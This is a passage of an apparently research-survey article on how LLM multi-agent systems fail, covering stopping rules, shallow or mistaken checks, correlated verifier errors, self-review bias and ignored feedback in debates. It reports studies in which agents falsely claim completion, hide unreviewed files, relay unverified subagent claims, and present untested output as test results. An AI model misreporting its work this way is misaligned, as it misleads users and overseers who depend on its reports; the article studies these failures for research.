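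The much larger *Aegis* dataset (2025) can't show how often agents make verification errors on their own, because the researchers injected its errors into the runs. It contains 24,843 errors in 9,533 runs, about 2.6 per run. The researchers spread these errors across 14 modes so that no single type would dominate, so the share of verification errors reflects the dataset's design. They built the dataset to train and test models that diagnose failures, and Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *VerifyMAS*.

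## Stopping before the task is done

Every multi-agent system needs a rule for ending a run. When the rule fails, agents may stop while there is still work to do (premature termination) or carry on when nothing useful remains (unaware of termination conditions). In the MAST data, the second label is twice as common as the first.

### How a run ends

Agents usually decide for themselves when they have finished. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined 17 widely used frameworks for building agents and found that 13 stop on a signal from the language model. Three stop on a rule that the surrounding program computes, and the documentation for the last one did not make clear how it stops.

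The signal to stop may be an agreed phrase, or marker. In ChatDev, either agent in a pair can end their subtask by writing one. If the program checks only for the marker, it will end a conversation even when the agents have overlooked half the request. Agents can also omit the marker. Wang and colleagues used 12 scripted scenarios to test a design that required a marker in the agents' reports. They found that 22.7% of runs stopped because a marker was missing, and 1.6% stopped because the agent wrongly reported completion.

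Other frameworks stop when the model replies without calling a tool, so they treat a progress note as a final answer. Under this rule, 45.5% of runs in the same experiment stalled because the agent wrote to the user when it should have acted. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, marks a run that stalls this way as "finished", although it has a separate status for stuck agents.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an extreme case of an agent ending its own run. The model, Qwen3.7-max, treated the end of a research task's first stage as the end of the task. It wrote a hypothesis, announced "Stopping" and offered to take the next instruction. The run ended after four turns and about 65 seconds, before the model had written any experiment code.

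When the number of turns is limited, the program, rather than an agent, ends the run at the maximum. It may also end a run when a time or cost budget runs out. Wang and colleagues call such a limit a "backstop, not evidence of task completion". It prevents endless loops, but it also ends a slow run that was about to succeed. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) sorted the failed runs of three systems by type and attributed 17.24% of failures in AutoGen-Code, 5.26% in RCLAgent and none in SWE-Agent to reaching the round limit. These percentages fit 5 failures out of 29 and 1 out of 19, so they are rough estimates. In a debate, a round limit may also stop the agents while they agree only temporarily, a problem that *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) examines.

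In a supervised team, one agent declares success for the others, and it may know their work only from their messages, which can be wrong. In one HyperAgent run, the editor reported that it had changed a function in the Flask web library. The executor's test then failed because the function did not accept the new parameter, and the executor concluded that the change was still missing. Cemri and colleagues labelled this premature termination, apparently because the editor had closed its subtask without making the edit. The test exposed the false report, but a planner relying only on the editor's message could have declared the bug fixed.

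### Early and late endings in the MAST traces

ChatDev's original prompts let the chief product officer agent end discussions with the CEO agent too soon. The prompts described the CEO as a decision-maker but did not give it the final say on when to stop. Cemri and colleagues rewrote them so that only the superior agent could end a conversation. Out of 32 programming tasks, the number of successes rose from 8 (25.0%) to 11 (34.4%). The researchers attribute part of this gain to the CEO's final say, but the rewrite also told the tester to look for edge cases, so the cause is unclear. The new prompt lets the CEO end conversations "when appropriate", without listing what it must check first.

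AppWorld's team still stops early, even though a supervisor is clearly in charge. Cemri and colleagues suggest that the team's star-shaped arrangement, with the supervisor at the centre, and its lack of a predefined workflow make it less obvious when to stop. In one AppWorld task, for example, the team must give five stars to every song in the user's playlists. No review phase follows the last rating, so the supervisor has to work out whether any songs remain.

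The explanation is plausible, but Cemri and colleagues did not test it. Magentic-One has the same star shape, and its orchestrator checks at every step whether the team has satisfied the request. Yet when Liu and colleagues compared it with ChatDev and MetaGPT, premature termination was more common in Magentic-One than expected, so checking regularly may not be enough. However, neither AppWorld nor Magentic-One has a dedicated verifier, so the shape of the team may not be the cause.

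The agents in the AG2 run had the opposite fault and kept going when they should have stopped. Their mathematics problem about gift bows was unsolvable because it gave neither the size of the bows nor the length of the ribbon. Each time the assistant agent pointed this out, its partner answered "Continue. Please keep solving the problem until you need to query", and asked for the final answer in a box.

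Cemri and colleagues label this run "unaware of termination conditions", but the assistant had correctly identified the problem as unsolvable. The prompt allowed it to finish only by giving a boxed answer, with no way to report that a problem had no solution. A wrong number in a box would presumably have ended the conversation. Cemri and colleagues revised the prompt to tell the assistant to put "None" in the box when a problem lacks data. A stopping rule therefore has to cover runs that legitimately end without a solution.

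### Does the workflow trade one fault for the other?

The runs with the two open models seem at first to show a trade-off between stopping too early and stopping too late. Each row covers 100 traces:

| System and model | Unaware of termination conditions | Premature termination |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder | 94 | 1 |
| MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 | 47 |
| ChatDev, CodeLlama | 97 | 25 |
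| MetaGPT, CodeLlama | 76 | 26 |

With Qwen2.5-Coder, ChatDev almost never stops too early but almost always fails to recognise that the task is done, while MetaGPT's main problem is early stopping. Their workflows may explain the difference. In ChatDev's paired conversations, a model that does not recognise that it has finished can go on for many rounds. MetaGPT's assembly line gives agents less opportunity to continue after the task is done, but it may also move unfinished work forward. ChatDev has more ending faults overall, with 95 compared with MetaGPT's 50.

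CodeLlama's runs do not fit a trade-off between stopping too early and failing to recognise when to stop. Early stopping is about equally common in both systems, and both often fail to recognise when to stop. In ChatDev, at least 22 of the 100 traces have both labels, because the counts for the two labels, 97 and 25, add up to 122. A single run can contain both faults. For example, the agents may end the design discussion too soon and then continue the code review for too long.

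Cemri and colleagues published failure rates for a smaller set of ChatDev and MetaGPT runs. The rates fit 30 runs of each system, apparently the GPT-4o runs whose results humans had graded. In each system, two runs had the late-ending label and one had the early-ending label. These runs don't show the large gap between the two workflows seen with Qwen2.5-Coder, so the workflow's effect seems to depend heavily on the model. Thirty runs are too few to rule out a smaller difference.

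The labels may also exaggerate the contrast. In ChatDev's runs with Qwen2.5-Coder, the annotator marked step repetition 96 times and unawareness of termination conditions 94 times. These could be two labels for the same behaviour, although the annotator does not always assign them together, since the counts in MetaGPT's runs with the same model are 35 and 3.

### False claims of completion in newer models

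Studies from 2026 include much newer models than the MAST traces do, but most test agents working alone. They also measure whether an agent reports that it has finished when it has not, which is narrower than premature termination.

Agents often falsely report success, although the rate depends on the setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the recorded state of the environment. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, agents falsely claimed success in 45–48% of failed runs when only the agent could change the environment. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also act, the figure was 3%. The customer's attempts to use the service may expose a failure before the agent can claim success. Among AppWorld runs in which coding agents explicitly stated their status, the rate was 75.8%.

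*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing collections of files small enough for each model to read at once. A file counted as touched if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Even by this measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the final report claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. Together, these two outcomes ranged from 59.0% of incomplete runs for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents missed 58.2% of the planted defects in runs where they falsely claimed full coverage, compared with 32.4% in runs where they touched every file.

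These rates apply to demanding reviews and would probably be lower elsewhere. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. But similar claims occur in ordinary use. In one session in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to verify that a feature worked. The agent reported that all ten tasks were complete, and the developer then hit an error because the database lacked a column. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong branch.

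Some new models make the opposite mistake. Wang and colleagues had agents on τ²-bench end each message with a tag for the stage they had reached, and compared the tags with the environment:

| Model | Correct while work was under way | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48.1% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra ignore a formatting error in its replies. Whenever the two newest models in this table gave a wrong tag after completion, the tag named an earlier stage. Some of these cases are debatable because the task ended with a transfer to a human while the customer's problem was still unsolved. The tendency to name an earlier stage also depends on the setting, since Claude Opus 5 gave the correct tag at the end 98.8% of the time in a scripted test.

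Robot-control agents can also fail to report that they are done. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made no explicit claim of success or failure in 70 of 75 attempts, and 69 of those ended at a budget limit. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) reports that InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but did not report this in 201 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report success in only four episodes. A system that waits for such a report would keep running after the work was finished, much like the late endings in MAST.

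### What changes when agents delegate

The best recent evidence on teams is a second experiment by Smyth and colleagues. In 1,200 runs, they gave six models the same file reviews, either requiring or forbidding the main agent to use subagents. Delegation increased the share of runs that touched every file. But when reviews were still incomplete, the models did not disclose the gap in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this rate was higher with delegation than without. For the GPT models, it was at or near 100% in both conditions.

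This does not prove that delegation makes agents less candid. With delegation, fewer reviews were incomplete, and those may have been the harder ones to report correctly. The main agent also may not have known what its subagents had skipped. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". HyperAgent's planner faced the same risk when the editor reported a change it had not made.

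An agent may also treat its own share of the work as the whole task. Wang and colleagues gave single agents an unfinished task, then took away a tool they needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no closer to completion. The experiment made both changes together, so it cannot show how much of the increase came from handing over the step. If the handover matters, teams are especially at risk because most of their agents depend on others to finish the task.

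### Who may stop, and on what evidence

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats who has authority and when the system stops as separate parts of a design. The ChatDev rewrite mostly changed who has authority, by giving a higher-ranking agent the decision to end a discussion. This can prevent a subordinate from ending it too soon, but it does not help a superior who has only the subordinate's word that the work is complete.

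*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes that an agent should only be able to request that a task end. The agent submits its claims with evidence for each, and an ordinary program compares them with a fixed description of the task and a record that nobody can alter. For the AppWorld playlist task, the record would have to show a rating for every song. The word "DONE", or another model's opinion that the answer looks plausible, would not be enough. *Bounded Loops* (2026) also uses a check that the working agent cannot modify to determine when the agent can stop, and adds that developers still need to measure how often the check accepts unfinished work.

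However, somebody has to write such a rule for each kind of task. A program can count rated songs, but it is much harder to specify when a chess game or a research report is complete. For unclear cases, *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling agent errors, recommends that agents delay stopping, re-evaluate the work or refer the decision to a supervisor. If the supervisor is another language model, it may be a poor judge. Advani tested five models as detectors of false success, with several prompts and full task descriptions. On τ²-bench, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, partly because they treated confident closing language as a sign that the work was done.

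## Missing, shallow and mistaken checks

A team of agents can work through its whole task and still deliver an error if its checks are missing, shallow or mistaken. MAST classifies missing and shallow checks as failure mode 3.2 and mistaken checks as failure mode 3.3.

### Missing checks

In one AG2 run that Cemri and colleagues describe, the agents had to work out a student's forgotten quiz score. Her other scores were 50, 80, 80, 60, 40, 90, 100 and 70, and the mean of all her scores was 70. The eight known scores add up to 570 and all nine must add up to 630, so the forgotten score is 60. The assistant agent miscounted the known scores as nine and so worked with ten scores in total, which would add up to 700. It answered 130, and neither agent tested this answer.

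The answer should have looked suspicious, since none of the other scores is above 100. Putting it back into the problem would also have exposed the error, because the mean of the nine scores would then be about 78. But a second check only helps if it does not repeat the original error. A checker that made the same counting mistake would divide 700 by ten, get 70 and confirm the wrong answer.

In another AG2 run, executing the code resembled a check but confirmed only the arithmetic. The problem asked how much a woman had spent on an aquarium, rocks, coral, fish food and 20 fish, but gave no price for the fish. The assistant wrote a program that set the cost of the fish at $20, apparently confusing their number with their price. Its partner ran the program, which printed 43.0, and the assistant gave $43 as the answer. No agent compared the program's figures with the problem.

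In a third run, the agents correctly calculated that a man had spent $4,500 at a market, but then calculated and submitted the $5,500 he had left, which was not the amount the problem required. Rereading the question would have caught this, but AG2's original prompt gave the assistant little reason to do so. The prompt's instruction was to continue "if you think the result is correct", with no request to test the result.

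### Shallow checks

Cemri and colleagues found that verifiers often looked for little more than missing comments or code that did not compile. Besides the chess program that compiled but broke the rules of chess, ChatDev produced a tic-tac-toe game that declared the wrong winner.

Compiling a chess program tests whether the code follows the rules of the programming language, not the rules of chess. ChatDev's system test goes further because the tester runs the program, but the tester works from error messages. A program that lets a bishop jump over a pawn produces no error message.

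The instruction in the tester's original prompt to "use the software as intended" may have made this worse. Someone who uses a chess program as intended makes only legal moves, and so never tests whether the program rejects illegal ones.

Whether a check is shallow depends on the task. A program that prints a greeting may need no testing beyond a single run.

### Mistaken checks

Cemri and colleagues chose the label "incorrect verification" because of MetaGPT's chess tests. The tests for the knight, bishop, rook, queen and king each place a piece on the board, move it once and check that the program allows the move. None checks that the program refuses a move, so a program that allowed every move would pass them all.

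The code that accompanies the tests lists possible moves only for pawns. For the other pieces, it returns an empty list, with the comment "Add more piece logic here". Checking this list before each move would rule out all five moves, so the draft could pass the tests only if the program didn't use the list or had further rules elsewhere.

The expected results may also be wrong. Cemri and colleagues do not show how the tests set up the board. If the pawns were on their usual starting squares, four of the five moves would be illegal, because pawns would block the bishop, rook and queen, and the king would land on its own pawn. The tests would then fail a correct chess program and pass a faulty one. On an otherwise empty board, all five moves would be legal.

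When the same model writes both the program and the tests, it may misunderstand the task the same way in both. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an essay on AI code review, cites research in which tests written by language models reflected the error patterns of the model that generated the code. These tests caught mistakes typical of language models but missed the more varied mistakes that human programmers make.

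Verifiers can also reject good work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents had to write programs that check solutions to a task. In all 36 configurations, these programs were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the false rejections in the analysed records came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. Such a verifier would pass any test that used only faulty solutions.

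### A test result that was "just an example"

Some checking failures do not get a verification label. In one HyperAgent run, the agents were fixing a bug in Matplotlib, a Python charting library. The executor, which runs tests, returned some output that it said was "just an example". The planner replied, "Thank you for running the test and providing the results", and treated the tests as passed.

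The executor had apparently not run the test, which would make this a missing check. It could also count as a mistaken check, because the planner drew the wrong conclusion from the output. Cemri and colleagues instead gave the run the labels for disobeying a role (1.2) and withholding information (2.4). These labels seem to describe a different agent, the navigator, which worked out possible repairs although that was not its job and did not tell the planner about them.

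One trace can't show how often a failed check goes unlabelled. But Cemri and colleagues appear to have used their published examples in the prompt for the LLM annotator, so this example may have led the annotator to label similar cases the same way.

### What an approval is worth

Most checkers are neither perfect nor useless, and a short calculation shows how much their approval should count. Suppose that a share *p* of a team's work is correct. The verifier approves correct work at rate *r* and faulty work at rate *f*. Then *pr* of all the work is correct and approved, while (1 − *p*)*f* is faulty and approved. The probability that a piece of approved work is correct is:

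*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The following rates are hypothetical. A quarter of the work is correct (*p* = 0.25), and the verifier approves 90% of correct work (*r* = 0.9):

| Faulty work approved (*f*) | Correct and approved | Faulty and approved | Approved work that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.5% of all work | 37.5% of all work | 37.5% |
| 10% | 22.5% of all work | 7.5% of all work | 75% |

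The lenient verifier approves nine out of ten correct solutions, but only 37.5% of the work it approves is correct. Approving every correct solution would raise that figure only to 40%, while reducing the false approval rate *f* from 50% to 10% would double it to 75%. A shallow check, such as whether code compiles, has a high *f* because nearly all code compiles, including wrong code. If *f* is as high as *r*, approval gives no information about whether the work is correct.

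Research on verifiers uses the same formula under other names. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls the result precision and defines a verifier's gain as its precision minus the share of solutions that were correct before verification. In the example, the gain is 12.5 percentage points for the lenient verifier and 50 for the strict one.

This gain is the improvement a team could expect if it kept producing new solutions until the verifier accepted one. Lu and colleagues tested the prediction on 144 solver-verifier pairs, and it fitted the results better with a limit of ten attempts per problem than with three. A strict verifier requires more attempts. In the example, the team would need about 1.7 attempts on average with the lenient verifier and 3.3 with the strict one.

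Lu and colleagues also warn against judging verifiers by accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. The lenient verifier is right 60% of the time, while one that rejected everything would be right 75% of the time, because three-quarters of the work is faulty. But a team with a verifier that rejected everything could never finish.

The calculation assumes that *r* and *f* stay the same whatever work the verifier receives. But a capable producer removes the obvious errors itself, so the errors that reach the verifier are likely to be hard to see. The verifier's false-approval rate may then rise as the producer improves.

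Now suppose that two checkers must both approve the work, each with *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5. If their errors are independent, both approve correct work 81% of the time and faulty work 25% of the time:

(0.25 × 0.81) / (0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.25) = 0.519

Requiring a second approval raises the share of approved work that is correct from 37.5% to 51.9%, but it also raises the share of correct work that is rejected from 10% to 19%. If the two checkers always agree, the share of approved work that is correct stays at 37.5%, despite twice as much checking.

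Most real pairs of checkers fall between independence and complete agreement. If each checker approves faulty work with probability *f*, and their verdicts on it have correlation *ρ*, both approve it with probability *f*² + *ρf*(1 − *f*). This equals *f*² when their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0) and *f* when they always agree (*ρ* = 1). The same formula with *r* in place of *f* applies to correct work.

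### A verifier that could not approve

Requiring several approvals can also fail for reasons unrelated to the checkers' judgement. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system of agents that searched for a proof of an open mathematical problem. In the problem, two people exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the goal is to find the largest share of the bits they can lose and still get the message across. Mathematicians have shown that the answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3. The system wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so no proof-checking program could test them.

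A prover agent wrote each attempt, and a coordinator decided whether it was presented as complete. If it was, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it separately, and all three had to approve. The researchers ran the system three times, using a different one of these models as the prover each time. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694. Of the 37 attempts, 12 reached the reviewers. Ten came from the Gemini run, two from the Claude run and none from the GPT-5.4 run.

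The reviewers approved none of the 12 unanimously. Ten of the 36 reviews, all from the Claude reviewer, contained no judgement. Eight of these had no output that the program could read, and two recorded an error connecting to the model. The program stored all ten as "not approved", just like real rejections. Because approval had to be unanimous, even a perfect proof would have failed in 10 of the 12 cases.

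Each rule makes sense separately. A technical failure should not let an unchecked proof through, and requiring unanimity is a cautious way to combine opinions. Together, the rules forced the verifier to reject almost every time. The runs finished normally, so the operators saw what looked like a series of unanimous rejections. Xu and colleagues classify the fault under both of MAST's labels for checks, which is reasonable because the system recorded a review that never took place as a rejection.

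The reviews that did work show why the researchers wanted more than one reviewer. Gemini approved three attempts that GPT-5.4 rejected, all of which gave 2/3 as the answer. With Gemini as the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution three times. Only two of the 12 attempts came from a run without Gemini as the prover, so at least one of the three that Gemini approved must have come from a run in which it was the prover.

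Xu and colleagues credit the diversity of the models for blocking these approvals. That may be right, but they did not have Gemini review the same attempts repeatedly, so they can't tell whether it would also have found the faults on another try. No expert examined the three disputed proofs, although the researchers still regard the problem as open. Twelve reviewed attempts at one problem are too few to estimate how often any of this would happen elsewhere.

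Rejected work also entered the system's shared memory. After each attempt, another agent extracted lemmas (smaller results that later proofs might use) from the proof and its reviews. Every review that reached the memory was part of a rejection, and 24 of the 93 lemmas came from these reviews. One of them reads: "Balancing *p* with ½ − ⅛*p* gives *p* = 4/9, not 5/8." The arithmetic is correct, but the reviewer wrote it to refute a particular proof, and it was stored without that context, so it looks like an established fact about the problem.

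Of the 1,469 answers that the memory system gave to provers, 174 (11.8%) cited at least one lemma from a review. Nearly all of these 174 answers went to the run that used GPT-5.4 as the prover. That run had produced no reviews of its own and used those in the shared memory. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the lemmas made later proofs worse.

The extracting agent was much better at screening proofs. Eight attempts in the memory came from a test in which the prover was told to invent an argument and claim success. The agent extracted an average of 0.25 lemmas from these attempts, compared with 3.82 from genuine ones. Its designers had prepared it for bad proofs but had not considered that a sound criticism could mislead someone who read only part of it.

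### How often models make the same mistakes

A second checker's usefulness depends largely on how often it makes the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

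A checker that solves the problem itself and compares answers will approve a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. Suppose it gets half of the producer's failed questions wrong, and chooses the producer's wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It will then approve 30% of the producer's wrong answers (0.5 × 0.6). Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to grade other models. This method overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company.

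Choosing models from different companies reduces the problem but does not remove it. Models from the same company agreed more often when they were wrong, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared company and design. A team that switches to a more capable checker may therefore get one whose remaining errors are more like those of the model it checks.

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate how much models' errors overlap, because many models can choose the same plausible wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

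Models also share errors on questions without answer options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. The average errors of two models on the same questions had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the measure. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's typical error. Asking the same model repeatedly can therefore average out the random part of its error, but not the part it makes every time.

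Two studies of language models as judges express this overlap as an equivalent number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), the judges chose the better of two answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

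The last column applies their correlations to the hypothetical pair of checkers above, with *p* = 0.25, *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5:

| Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Work correct after two approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges, for comparison | 0 | All of them | 51.9% |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 | 47.7% |
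| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 | 42.4% |

The last column only illustrates the size of the effect, because neither study had judges approve or reject the work of an agent team. If the checkers are as correlated as the three newest models, a second approval adds about 5 percentage points to the 37.5% from a single checker, compared with more than 14 if the checkers are independent.

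Unanimous agreement can give false confidence for the same reason. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore be defensible readings, so the gap could be smaller for tasks with clear answers.

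Correlated judges can still be accurate. The three models with a correlation of 0.56 were right 92% of the time on average in the same test, compared with 63% for the ten judges based on small models. If a checker is wrong 8% of the time, on correct and faulty work alike, and *p* = 0.25, one approval makes the work 79% likely to be correct, far better than two independent approvals from the lenient checkers. A second approval with a correlation of 0.56 raises this to 86%, while an independent one would raise it to 98%. Unusual errors are therefore not a good enough reason to choose a poor checker.

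Mixing strong and weak judges helped modestly in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The errors of the newest models they tested correlated at only 0.07 with those of the small open models. Adding five small-model judges to six stronger ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised majority-vote accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three newest models alone reached 93.3%.

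Giving checkers different things to look for may reduce the overlap more. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) used four agents that looked for logic errors, security flaws, performance problems and poor style. Their findings had correlations of 0.05 to 0.25 on 99 code samples, and the four together scored 39.7 percentage points higher than the average single agent. Some of this independence is by design, since a style checker and a security checker have little reason to report the same bug. If any one agent can reject the code, the team will reject at least as much correct code as its strictest checker would.

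### Models that check their own work

ChatDev's reviewer ran on the same model as its programmer, so it was judging work much like its own. Several recent studies suggest that this makes a reviewer more likely to approve faulty work.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, mathematics and factual questions. The models checked their own solutions, those of related models and those of unrelated models. Checking produced the smallest gains when models checked their own solutions and the largest when they checked those of unrelated models. When checking their own solutions, models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to approve a wrong answer.

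Similarity seems to be part of the explanation, since models approved each other's mistakes more often when their written solutions were more alike. Another reason is that some models already check their work while solving a problem. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. If that first check misses an error, a second one by the same model may miss it too. Lu and colleagues tested open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in today's largest models.

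*Verification Mirage* (2026) used questions about medical images to test whether models favour their own answers in general or their own errors in particular. A general preference would raise *r* as well as *f*, and do less damage than a bias toward errors. The models could favour their own answers whether they were right or wrong, but on average the preference was stronger when the answers were wrong. This fits the idea that the misreading that produced an error also makes it look right to the checker.

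The bias depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts when a program has confirmed the corrections are right. Four models showed little or no resistance. ChatDev's reviewer had no such confirmation and had to find the illegal chess moves itself.

A model may not check its own work much better in a fresh conversation. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. The same model then reviewed them, either in the original conversation or in a new one. On a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms, it scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in the new one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

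Using a different model for one of two reviews had a larger effect. Two reviews by Claude in new conversations found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

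These results need caution because Song is the sole author, has no raw output for Claude's reviews and had to exclude one set whose origin was doubtful. The experiment may also understate the problem of self-checking, because Claude did not make the planted errors itself, and a model may easily recognise an error it would never write. Even so, the best of these pairs missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

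## Feedback that is given but not acted on

Finding an error helps only if an agent then corrects it. Findings on how often this step fails vary widely, largely because studies count different things. In the MAST data, ignoring another agent's input is one of the rarest failure modes. But two studies from 2026 report that failed runs often contained a correction, or evidence of the error, that the agents did not use.

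### Ignored input in the MAST data

Ignored input makes up less than 2% of the labels in both the second and third versions of the MAST paper, but Cemri and colleagues report many cases in runs with CodeLlama. This table gives the number of traces with the label out of 100:

| Model | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 42 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2 | 12 |

If the earlier estimate of the total number of labels is right, at most about 1% of the other 1,242 traces have this label. Most of those runs used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

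This doesn't necessarily mean that stronger models pay more attention to each other. The label doesn't distinguish an agent that ignores a review from one that can't carry it out, and CodeLlama may often have been unable to write the correction. The annotator may also miss cases in other runs, because it has to connect an objection with unchanged code that may appear thousands of lines later.

A ChatDev run from the first version of the paper shows how hard the label is to apply. The task was to write a game like Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word. Cemri and colleagues report that the programmer talked to the CTO and other agents over seven cycles without updating its original code. The finished game was playable but had only five words.

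Cemri and colleagues present this as an example of unproductive conversation and do not report what the other agents asked for. If one of them asked for a longer word list, the programmer ignored correct feedback. If none did, the fault lay with the agents who should have noticed that the list was too short. The third version of the paper uses another ChatDev Wordle game with a fixed word list as an example of failure to follow the task specification. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can look the same whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it or the system lost it.

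### Corrections in failed debates

Feedback is easier to trace in a debate, where every agent answers the same question. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by researchers at Virginia Tech, examines debates among three, five or seven agents. In most of them, the agents answered independently in the first round. They then read each other's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could change their own answers. A debate ended when the agents agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator chose the final answer.

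The researchers ran 7,300 tasks covering finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, programming and questions that combine several facts. Of these, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 of them after more than one round. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each of these failed debates and proposed labels for its faults, which the researchers organised into a taxonomy.

Recovery or correction failures appeared in 94.9% of the 3,211 failed debates, and consensus or decision failures in 83.4%. A recovery failure means that the group fails to "detect, repair, or preserve the better-supported answer" after an error, a disagreement or a chance to correct it. Debates usually went past the first round because the agents disagreed, and all the failed debates ended with a wrong answer. Most of them therefore fit the definition almost automatically, which makes the 94.9% figure less striking than it looks.

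The narrower labels are more informative:

| Label | What the agents do | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | Keep a flawed interpretation after a correction or an alternative appears | 62.1% |
| Premature consensus | Agree too early, or follow the majority, without checking the answer | 59.6% |
| Ignored or weakly adopted correction | Do not take up a correction strongly enough to change the result | 21.7% |
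| Corrective signal ignored | Do not use a helpful correction, contradiction, test result or warning | 15.4% |

The labels in the last two rows come closest to MAST's ignored input category. Between 22% and 37% of the failed debates have at least one of them, depending on how much the two overlap.

To check the labels, three annotators described in their own words what had gone wrong in each of 200 failed debates, and 93.4% of the errors they named matched one of the taxonomy's narrow labels. The automatic labels scored 0.84 against the final human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that people see the same faults, but the annotators and the model were both explaining runs already known to have failed.

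### The same faults in successful debates

The researchers compared 500 successful debates with 2,277 failed ones to find out which faults matter. All the debates had lasted more than one round, and none involved programming.

| Fault | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery or correction failure | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus or decision failure | 51% | 93% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
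| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Error in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one mistake. The researchers conclude that successful and failed debates differ in whether the agents recover from their mistakes.

However, GPT-5.4-nano labelled the failed debates using a prompt to identify what had contributed to the failure, and the successful ones using a prompt to identify any errors, which did not reveal the outcome. Knowing that a debate ended in a wrong answer makes it easier to decide that the agents agreed too early. The equal rates of reasoning errors suggest that the prompt did not inflate every label, but judgements about consensus and recovery depend more on hindsight.

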